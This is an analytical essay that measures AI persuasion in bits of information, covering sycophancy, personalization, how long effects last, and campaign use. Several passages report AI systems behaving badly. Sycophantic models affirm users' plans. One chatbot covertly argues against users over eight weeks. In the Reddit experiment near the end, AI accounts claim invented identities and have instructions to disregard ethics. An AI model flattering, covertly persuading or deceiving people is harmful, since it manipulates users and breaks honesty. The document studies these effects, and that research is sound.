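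These capacities combine the effect of harmful advice with that of good advice, because the helpful version was not a neutral baseline. People who used it switched to the good option in about 30% of cases. The capacities are also based only on whether someone switched to any harmful option. If Sabour and colleagues had assigned the AI a random target among all four options and recorded which one people preferred, the limit would have been 2 bits instead of 1. The experiment had about 40 people in each group and no real consequences, so it is weaker evidence than the one on index funds.

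### What gets lost between person and model

An AI model can perform very well on its own and still be of little use to the people it advises. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) both discuss a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. When the researchers gave medical scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

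The loss is even larger when measured in bits. If there are ten equally likely conditions and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine, an answer that is right 94.9% of the time carries 2.87 bits about the true condition, and one that is right 34.5% of the time carries 0.32 bits. That is a drop of almost 90%, compared with less than two-thirds for accuracy.

Information could be lost in either direction between the person and the model. The person first has to describe the problem well enough for the model to recognize it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* blames this step, arguing that models learn to continue from what a user has written rather than to notice what is missing. A doctor would ask for the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the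 referral letter and questioning the patient agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

The person then has to draw the right conclusion from the reply. A model might list the correct condition among several others, explain it in terms the person doesn't understand, or give an answer the person doesn't believe. The two overall percentages don't show how much each step contributed. If people conveyed enough information 60% of the time and drew the right conclusion from 60% of correct replies, the success rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 94.9%, or about 34%. If only one step failed, it would have to fail about 64% of the time to produce the same rate. Researchers could estimate each step's contribution by checking how often the model's replies included the correct condition.

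Only the second step limits an AI's power to steer people. A model needs someone's symptoms to diagnose them correctly, but it could try to convince everyone that they had the same illness without knowing any symptoms. The low success rate therefore does not imply that this power is low. To measure it, researchers would have to make the model suggest randomly chosen conditions and record what people concluded, which would be acceptable only with invented patients.

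### Advisers that agree with the user

Many models tend to agree with users or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Because the user's own opinion determines sycophantic advice, it is hard to tell whether a user who follows the advice was influenced by it.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

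| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and participants rated it as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The data don't rule out that the AI lowered donations by up to about £10, or 0.03 bits.

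The chat records may explain why people liked the advice so much but responded to it so little. The AI affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It also adapted to the person it was advising. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

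So information had passed from the user to the AI, as in the earlier example of an AI that repeats a reader's answer back. The null result can't show that AI advice has a low capacity, because Maier and colleagues randomized who gave the advice but not what it said. They cite an experiment in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI. If they had told the AI to advise half the participants to donate everything and the other half to donate nothing, the two groups' donations might have differed greatly.

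An adviser who agrees with people can still affect them differently from one who disagrees. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom most human readers had judged to be in the wrong. In the second, 800 participants were randomly assigned a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI and discussed a real conflict from their own lives with it.

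After talking with the sycophantic AI about their own conflict, people rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The published confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.6 and 1.9 points, so the effects amount to roughly 0.07 and 0.012 bits. The AI affected people's intentions much less than their judgments of themselves, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

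In experiments on numerical advice by Schultze and colleagues, advice close to a person's first estimate often left the estimate unchanged but made the person more confident. An adviser who agrees may therefore make people surer of a plan they might otherwise have reconsidered. The weight of advice doesn't measure this influence, because it tracks only changes in the estimate.

Participants in both experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again. Training models on users' ratings would therefore tend to make them more sycophantic. It is less clear whether sycophancy also makes people follow advice more often. In the British trial of personal advice, overall sycophancy did not predict who followed the advice, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery in particular to higher rates of following it.

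People don't always prefer an adviser who endorses their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. Participants most often wanted to consult the third adviser, which received 40% of their choices, 8 to 10 percentage points more than either of the others.

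This suggests that an AI could keep people's trust while steering them away from their first inclination, as long as it argued from what they care about. The quality of the argument seems to matter too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire, so some participants may not have wanted it. They also recorded which adviser people would consult, not what people did. Participants were more reluctant to let an AI act for them than to consult it. When they considered new tasks, they rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about which to consult and 38% of choices about which should act on their behalf.

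## Differences between people as noise or as opportunity

Two people can read the same argument and react in opposite ways. An experiment that averages their reactions treats the difference as noise, but an AI that could predict each person's reaction could exploit it. The conversions into bits and the worked examples are again new calculations.

### When opposite reactions cancel out

Suppose half the population are traditionalists, half are reformers, and 50% of each group support a policy. A text that appeals to tradition raises support to 60% among traditionalists and lowers it to 40% among reformers. A text that appeals to change does the reverse. Overall support stays at 50% whichever text the AI sends to everyone. Each text therefore has an average effect of zero, and the capacity calculated from the pooled sample is also zero, no matter how many people take part.

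An AI that knows each reader's group can do much more. It can raise support to 60% by sending everyone the text that suits their group, or lower it to 40% by sending everyone the other text. The choice between these two aims carries 0.029 bits per person, the same as a choice between two opposing arguments that work equally well on everybody.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the AI often misjudges the reader.

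| How often the AI identifies the group correctly | Support when the AI tries to raise it | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 52% | 0.001 bits |
| 75% | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 90% | 58% | 0.019 bits |
| 100% | 60% | 0.029 bits |

If the researchers know which group each reader is in but the AI doesn't, the researchers can calculate 0.029 bits of information within each group, because each reader's answer depends on the text. But the AI still can't raise or lower support, since it doesn't know which text to send to whom.

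### Capacity with and without context

Salge and colleagues describe the general rule for empowerment. An agent's actions may have different effects in different states of the world, so the agent's capacity depends on how much it knows about the current state. They compare three quantities:

C(no context) ≤ C(some context) ≤ C(full state).

The left-hand capacity is computed from a single table of probabilities, averaged over all states. The middle one averages the separate capacities for each situation the agent can recognize, and the right-hand one averages those for each state of the world. Averaging several tables into one can reduce the differences between texts but can't increase them, so ignoring context never raises the capacity and can lower it to zero, as with the traditionalists and reformers.

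An agent rarely needs to know everything about the state. Salge and colleagues also define the smallest context that gives the full capacity. In the example, that context is the reader's group. Once the AI knew the group, learning the reader's age, job and income would not increase the capacity.

For a yes-or-no outcome and small effects, the value of context has a simple form. Let d be the difference that a choice between two texts makes to one reader's chance of saying yes. Capacity depends on the square of d. A pooled experiment gives the square of the average d, while full knowledge of the readers gives the average of d², and

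average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

When readers start from similar rates, pooling them underestimates capacity by an amount proportional to the variance of the effect between people. Suppose a text raises support from 50% to 90% in one reader out of ten and has no effect on the rest. The pooled effect is 4 percentage points, which corresponds to a capacity of 0.001 bits per person. If the AI and the observer both know which readers are susceptible, the average capacity is 0.015 bits per person, about 13 times as much.

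### One bit per cell, or three

Biologists ran into this problem when they measured how well single cells sense their surroundings. The input was the dose of a chemical signal, and the outcome was the cell's response. In *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011) exposed mouse cells to different concentrations of TNF, a protein involved in inflammation, and after 30 minutes measured how much of another protein had entered each cell's nucleus. The capacity was 0.92 bits, barely enough to tell whether any TNF was present. Several other signalling pathways also had capacities of about 1 bit.

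Each cell received only one dose. A weak response to a strong dose could therefore mean that the cell responded erratically, or that it always responded weakly. Cheong and colleagues had some evidence that individual cells responded consistently. When they followed cells over time, a fluorescent protein built up at a steady rate in each one, but the rate differed from cell to cell.

Andrews and Brent (2025), in *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision*, separated stable differences between cells from noise. They reanalysed microscope images of yeast cells that glowed in response to a mating pheromone. The data covered roughly 100 cells at each of five doses, with 14 measurements of each cell. They compared each cell's brightness with the average for its dose and time. If a cell stayed brighter than average throughout, it differed from the others in a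 stable way, and only the variation around its own usual level could be noise.

Part of that variation came from the microscope. Random events inside a cell should produce variation that grows with the square root of brightness, while a flickering lamp produces variation in direct proportion to brightness. Andrews and Brent found the square-root pattern at low brightness and the proportional pattern at high brightness, so they could estimate the noise within cells separately. They attributed 91% of the variation to stable differences between cells, 8% to measurement error and 1% to noise within cells.

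The capacity was 1.35 bits for a randomly chosen cell and 3.14 bits for an average cell whose usual level is known. The second figure is enough to distinguish almost nine doses, but it depends on a smooth curve fitted between the doses, because measurements at five doses can show at most 2.3 bits. Andrews and Brent used the population's average response curve for every cell, but they point out that shifting or stretching a cell's curve along the dose axis wouldn't change its capacity. Yeast cells can respond to the pheromone only once, so nobody could test the same cell at two doses.

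Keshelava, Solis and colleagues (2018), in *High capacity in G protein-coupled receptor signaling*, exposed each of 433 human cells five times to each of seven concentrations of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, and recorded the rise in calcium inside the cell. This gave them a separate table of response probabilities for each cell. The average capacity was 2.06 bits, or 1.65 bits without interpolation between doses, whereas earlier experiments with one dose per cell had found about 1 bit in similar pathways.

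An average can hide large differences in capacity. Goetz, Akl and Dixit (2024), in *The ability to sense the environment is heterogeneously distributed in cell populations*, estimated a separate capacity for each cell in two pathways. The pooled data gave about 1 bit, but most individual cells had a higher capacity, and many came close to the limit of 2 bits set by the number of doses. For one pathway, they confirmed the estimates with recordings of cells given several doses in succession. They also identified measurable traits that predicted which cells were good at sensing.

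Even partial context can help. In *Robustness and Information Transfer within IL-6-induced JAK/STAT Signalling*, the capacity rose from 0.7 bits to 1 bit when the researchers included only cells with similar amounts of one protein. Andrews and Brent raised the figure for a random yeast cell from 1.35 to 2.01 bits by dividing its response by the brightness of a second protein that didn't react to the pheromone. A persuasion researcher could similarly use answers to unrelated questions to identify people who tend to pick high numbers on any scale.

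### Where people differ from cells

Much of the spread in opinion ratings probably also comes from stable differences, since people hold different views before they read anything. Researchers can account for these differences by asking for opinions beforehand. If earlier opinions explained three-quarters of the variance in answers, the remaining standard deviation would be 15 points instead of 30. The 13.8-point effect of the unrestricted AI in the experiments with debaters would then carry 0.14 bits instead of 0.037.

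However, this correction makes influence easier to detect without giving the AI any new way to exert it. The yeast cells differed mainly in how brightly they responded, and all of them responded more to higher doses, so anyone who wanted them to glow as brightly as possible would give every cell the highest dose. Knowing about individual people helps an AI choose its text only if the best text differs from person to person.

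The other difference is that reading changes the reader. When Keshelava and colleagues gave cells 20 identical pulses, each response was about 1% weaker than the last, so they gave the doses in rising order instead of at random to limit the effect of this fatigue. When a person reads an argument a second time, it may have no effect because it failed or because it had already persuaded them. An experimenter therefore can't simply show someone the same text five times and treat the variation in their answers as noise.

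### What personalization has achieved

If people respond differently to different texts, an AI that knows something about its reader should be more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this in three ways. First, the researchers gave the AI the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of that rating. Second, they trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine other facts, such as age and party. Third, they trained a scoring model to use the same facts when picking each reply. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than 1 point. Adding 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4 points would raise the capacity by about 9%.

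The comparison probably understates the value of knowing the reader, because an AI without the personal information could still learn about people from their replies. Fixed messages avoid this problem, but experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring them either.

The best-known result in favour of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with human opponents who lacked this information, GPT-4 with it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. Without it, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could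 be due to chance.

The 81.2% figure therefore combines the effect of personal information with the effect of replacing a person with an AI, though *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the first effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as significant, but published a correction in September 2026 after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%.

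If half of the participants would have agreed without personalization, the corrected estimate implies that personalization raises agreement to about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the result is compatible with both the tiny effect in the larger study and an effect many times bigger. Human debaters who received the personal facts did no better than those who didn't.

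Other experiments compare a text that matches the reader with one that matches somebody else. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages fitted their political ideology. They were also willing to give the politician slightly more money, about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of difference in liberalism. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports small but consistent effects for advertisements matched to personality. Its simulation implies that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lead about 2.5 more people in 100 to rate an advertisement as persuasive, but people can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it.

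*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donations after generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored messages. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than the other two, but correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies. This suggests that the match matters, though a good generic message may already capture most of the benefit. A badly matched message could also fail simply because readers notice it is meant for somebody else.

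### Learning from data who responds to what

Most of these experiments relied on a language model's guess about how to tailor the text to a reader's traits. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) instead describes targeting based on earlier participants' reactions. According to MIT News, the researchers showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about immigration reform or a universal basic income. A machine learning model then used the results to predict which advertisement would work best for which people. More than 5,000 new participants saw the advertisement chosen for them, the best one overall, a random one or only basic information.

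Matching advertisements to people by one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. A 70% gain would nearly triple the number of bits. Matching on more traits, up to four, added nothing further. The benefit varied greatly between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone responds alike. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites further evidence from a study of deceptive AI arguments, whose effects depended on people's earlier views, their knowledge of the topic and how much it mattered to them. Considering extra traits brought no gain, perhaps because age and moral values do not affect which advertisement works, or because 23,000 people are too few to learn how several traits combine.

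Human intuition may be no better than a language model's. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that campaigners struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they judge how it will affect people unlike them.

### Alike, or hard to predict?

A small gain from personalization could mean that people hardly differ in which text suits them, or that they differ a lot but the AI can't predict how. A simple model shows how weakly the gain alone distinguishes these cases. Suppose an AI chooses between two texts that are equally persuasive on average. The difference between their effects varies from person to person, following a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the AI's predictions have a correlation of r with the true differences. If it always sends the text it expects to work better, the average gain over sending everyone the same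 text is

rσ/√(2π), or about 0.4rσ.

The table shows how different people would have to be to produce the 0.43-point gain from the large political study.

| Correlation between prediction and truth | Standard deviation of the difference between people | Gain if the AI could predict perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 10.8 points | 4.3 points |

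Personalization has already reached its limit in the top row, but a better model of the reader could make it ten times as effective in the bottom row.

Most experiments can't be used to distinguish these rows because each person sees only one text about an issue. A participant who changed their mind after reading a set of statistics might have responded just as well to a personal story, or not at all. Researchers can compare average effects between groups, such as men and women, but any variation in susceptibility that depends on traits they didn't measure looks like noise.

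The evidence on AI is also thin. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly tested personalization.

### Many messages per person

To find out how much people differ, researchers would have to show each person many messages and measure the response to each. Because a person can read a text for the first time only once, they could test whether each person responds consistently to different texts of the same kind, such as statistics or personal stories.

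Suppose 1,000 people each read texts on 40 unrelated issues. For each person, researchers randomly choose 20 issues to present with statistics and use stories for the rest. Participants rate their agreement before and after each text. The researchers can then separate four sources of variation: some people are easier to persuade in general, some texts are more persuasive for everyone, some people respond better to one kind of text, and the rest is noise. Only the third gives an AI a reason to send different people different kinds of text.

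If noise gives individual changes in opinion a standard deviation of 20 points, one person's average responses to the two kinds of text will typically differ by about 6 points through chance alone, which is too much to be sure of anyone's preference. But the researchers could split the 40 issues into two halves and check whether the people who favoured stories in one half also did so in the other. The correlation between the halves should be about 0.24 if true preferences have a standard deviation of 5 points, and close to zero if people don't differ. With 1,000 people, chance would typically shift the correlation by only 0.03, so the experiment could easily distinguish these cases.

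It would also show how much an AI could gain by learning a person's preferences. After all 40 texts, the estimates of people's preferences would have a correlation of about 0.62 with their true preferences. Sending each person the kind of text they appeared to prefer would then gain about 1.2 points on average, compared with 2.0 points if their preferences were known perfectly. To confirm this gain, the researchers would need to use the estimates to choose new texts for the same people and compare the results with those from the best single kind of text.

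Randomizing the order of the texts, which Keshelava and colleagues avoided with their cells, would stop fatigue from favouring either kind. But fatigue could still weaken all the later responses, and people could still guess the experiment's purpose and try to answer consistently. Spreading the texts over several weeks would help with both problems, but more participants would drop out. The design would also miss preferences that apply to a single issue, as when a person responds to stories about health care but to statistics about tax.

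Some senders could collect similar data in the course of their business. David Rand, who worked on the microtargeting study, told MIT News that a company selling products online learns whether each person bought something and can keep improving its targeting. Political campaigns find it much harder to learn what individual voters think or how they vote. An AI that talks with the same people repeatedly and sees what they do after its advice would be closer to the seller's position.

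## How long effects last and how they fare in ordinary use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to read or talk with an AI and measured the outcome within minutes. In ordinary life, people forget arguments, hear opposing ones and ignore most of the messages they get. A few studies have followed participants for months or tested AI persuasion during everyday use, and they found much weaker effects. As before, the conversions into bits and the worked examples are new calculations, which assume that answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points.

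### After one month and after ten

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on participants' opinions remained a month after they talked with GPT-4o. The number of bits is proportional to the square of the effect, so only 13% to 18% of the bits remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had a longer follow-up. Of the 4,055 people in its three opinion experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

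| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect five to ten months later | Share of bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | about 2% |
| Human experts and ordinary workers | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | about 0.3% |

The AI's effect fell from 0.033 bits to 0.0007. The confidence interval for its later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so between 0.1% and 7% of the original bits could remain. The human persuaders' later effect could easily be zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but participants returned at similar rates whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The AI's lead of 1.5 points also remained after several corrections for people who didn't come back.

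An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The team had considered that the AI's long, rapid replies might leave people little time to think of objections. If so, its effect might have faded faster than theirs, because psychologists have found that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought.

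Results from other follow-ups vary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the effect of spoken conversations with that model on political opinions was only 0.8% a week later. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI argue against people's conspiracy beliefs. They followed the participants for two months and described the reduction in belief as durable. Corrections of factual beliefs may last longer than changes in political opinion, because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a political issue.

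Talking with an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children no longer had a detectable effect on donations about four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it away. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 percentage points to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

But the charity still had the money from the first round. Fading matters less when people can act right after reading, because a later change of mind doesn't undo a donation or a signature. It matters more for a vote months away, unless the AI can choose to start the conversation the day before people vote.

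### Why monthly conversations don't simply add up

An AI could try to make up for fading by talking to people again. The simplest forecast assumes that opinions fade at a constant rate and that every conversation works as well as the first. To fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, an effect must lose about 17% of its remaining size each month. If someone has one conversation a month, the shift then grows until each month's loss cancels the gain from a new conversation:

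shift after each conversation = 12.9 / (1 − 0.826) = 74 points.

The shift would fall to 61 points just before the next conversation and would average nearly 70 points over the month. That average is impossible for anyone who starts at 50 on a 0-to-100 scale, because they can move at most 50 points.

The forecast's constant loss of 17% a month would leave 83% of the effect after one month, but the experiments with GPT-4o found that about 40% remained. Opinions seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. The table compares two constant rates with a curve that fits both follow-ups, where the share left after t months is 0.4 × t^−0.43. The curve is only a rough guide because the follow-ups involved different AI models and issues.

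| Pattern of fading | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months | Shift after 12 monthly conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, fitted to the later follow-up | 83% | 15% | 67 points |
| Constant rate, fitted to the one-month follow-up | 40% | 0.01% | 21 points |
| Fast at first, then slow | 40% | 15% | 43 points |

The last curve fits the data best, but its long-run forecast is also absurd, because the shift would grow without limit as the conversations continued. The assumption that every conversation works as well as the first must therefore be wrong too. An argument can't persuade a reader who has already accepted it, and people who were easy to persuade may have moved as far as they ever will.

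Suppose instead that the AI can move a person by at most 20 points, and that each conversation closes the same share of the remaining gap. The first conversation closes 12.9 of the 20 points, or 64.5%. Monthly conversations would then hold the shift at 15 to 18 points just after each one, depending on which of the two constant rates applies, so repetition would maintain the effect without making it much larger.

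People may also grow used to an AI's style. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), by Schoenegger and colleagues, reports that AI became less persuasive as participants interacted with it more during the experiment, but human persuaders showed no such decline. The researchers suggest that participants had learned to recognize the AI's style. But this happened within one experiment, and an AI that remembered earlier conversations could bring new arguments each time. Nobody has yet tested whether months of repeated conversations sustain, strengthen or weaken a persuasive effect.

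### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A field experiment by Kalla tested repeated persuasion during everyday use by giving 3,160 participants access to a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

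Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by an estimated 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth as much as the single open conversation. The true covert effect may be zero. If each group had about 1,050 people, chance alone would typically shift the estimate by about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the researchers adjusted for earlier opinions.

One of several possible explanations for the gap is that the topic rarely came up, so many people never encountered the argument. If the covert argument worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who saw it and had no effect on anyone else, the average result would mean that only about one person in eleven saw it.

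Some of the covert effect may also have faded before the researchers measured it. If people encountered the arguments at an even rate over the eight weeks, and the effects faded at the constant rate fitted to the one-month follow-up, about half of the effect would have been gone by the end. That would explain a factor of two, but the gap is more than tenfold. For limited exposure to explain the rest, about one person in five would need to have encountered the argument.

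Covert text may also be weaker because a chatbot that has to hide its aim can fit only a few claims into an answer about something else. The unrestricted AI in the experiments with debaters made about 37 claims per conversation. Secrecy itself probably didn't weaken the text, because people in other experiments resisted more when they knew an AI was trying to persuade them.

The setting also differed. People who ask a chatbot for help with a household budget are thinking about the budget rather than the policy that an openly persuasive conversation would focus on.

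Researchers could separate these causes by varying one at a time. In one group, the chatbot could bring up the policy every week, so that everyone saw the argument. Another group could have the open conversation at the start of the eight weeks and answer the questions at the end, which would show how much the effect fades.

The chat records could also allow a fair test of the argument on people who met it, by comparing only those in each group who raised the policy. People who used the unmodified chatbot sometimes raised it too, and the covert chatbot didn't try to persuade anyone until they first mentioned it, so people in both groups should have been equally likely to raise it. Comparing people who raised the policy with people who didn't would be unfair, because they may differ in their interest in politics.

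Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume everyone will have such a conversation, but it doesn't apply to users who start one themselves, for example by asking an AI which policy is better.

### When most people never engage

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, since people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step because everyone in them receives the message.

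Suppose a conversation raises support for a policy from 50% to 60% among people who take part, and only one person in ten does. Average support rises by 1 percentage point, a tenth of the effect in the experiment. The loss in bits depends on what the observer knows. If f is the share of people who engage and C is the capacity among them, the capacity per person contacted is

about f²C if nobody records who engaged, and
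fC if the observer knows who engaged.

If f is one in ten, the bits fall by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second, assuming the choice of text doesn't affect who engages.

People who don't reply dilute the measured effect, as in the pooled samples discussed earlier, unless the observer can exclude them. A company whose AI holds the conversations knows who replied, so it can measure the effect with less dilution than someone who sees only an election result.

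Tadepalli gives a real engagement rate from one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, which reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted with AI text messages replied. The table applies the 10-point effect to that rate.

| Share who engage | Average effect | Bits per person, engagement recorded | Bits per person, engagement unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 pp | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| 10% | 1 pp | 0.0007 | 0.00007 |
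| 1.7% | 0.17 pp | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

Of the voters who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If a campaign contacted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply, and 170 to 340 would keep talking that long. If the conversations persuaded 10% of those who replied, the campaign would gain about 170 supporters.

An effect that small is very hard to detect. If researchers had the AI text a randomly chosen half of all voters and compared the two halves, they would need about 2.7 million people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 points. If they instead texted everyone and randomly gave those who replied either a persuasive or a neutral conversation, they would need about 780 replies to detect the 10-point effect, which means texting about 46,000 people. This second design measures the AI's effect on people who reply, and multiplying that effect by the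 reply rate gives the effect on the whole population.

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin argues that researchers have neglected the number of people who see a message. A message's total effect is its effect per person multiplied by the number of people it reaches. Reach varies far more across digital content than persuasiveness does. A post that persuades each reader twice as well as another still has a much smaller total effect if the other post reaches a thousand times as many readers.

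### Elections and influence campaigns

Tadepalli cites the 2026 midterms as evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli would have expected Republicans to beat their polls if AI persuasion had caused a late swing.

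The midterms count against claims that AI already swings elections by several points, but they don't show how persuasive a conversation is to someone who has one. Most of the money went on advertisements, which are fixed in advance, while the large effects in experiments come from conversations. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and they would already include any persuasion that happened before they were taken. A shift of 0.17 points from text conversations would be undetectable given a polling error of four points.

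Text conversations were also a small and recent part of these campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published in October 2026, describes a growing number of candidates trying them, such as Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to reach more voters than staff and volunteers could. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day. They recorded what voters cared about but only sometimes tried to change their minds.

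Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI persuasion is real but argues that getting people's attention is the main obstacle to using it. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. Because AI text costs very little to produce, most of the $48 to $75 probably pays for attention. Making the text free would therefore hardly change the cost per persuaded voter, although making it twice as persuasive would roughly halve it.

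Simon and Tadepalli agree that getting attention is hard, but Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for experiments hold their views less firmly than others. If so, the effect would shrink even among people who engage. The experiment that randomizes conversations among people who reply would test this directly.

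*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. They expect most people to keep following little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve. People may also resent AI persuasion. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with. They reacted more negatively when the campaign tried to persuade them, and also when it used AI. But people may react differently to a real message.

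Foreign influence operations have so far had little visible success. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two more recent and more elaborate operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fake journalists and a fake think tank. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain.

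Opinion may be the wrong outcome to measure. According to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Russian operations now rarely try to change people's beliefs and instead try to change what they talk about. Researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media to Google searches. A survey that asked only whether people supported Ukraine could find no effect even if the stories changed what thousands of people discussed. If an operation could choose which of eight stories people searched for, that choice could carry up to 3 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for the answer to a yes-or-no question.

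### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich studied how AI persuades people who haven't volunteered for an experiment. Without asking users for consent, the team ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyse the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that moderators later released. None of the accounts revealed that it was an AI.

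AI models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose which one to publish by comparing them in a tournament. Some replies were tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of violence. At least some of the accounts had instructions to disregard ethical considerations.

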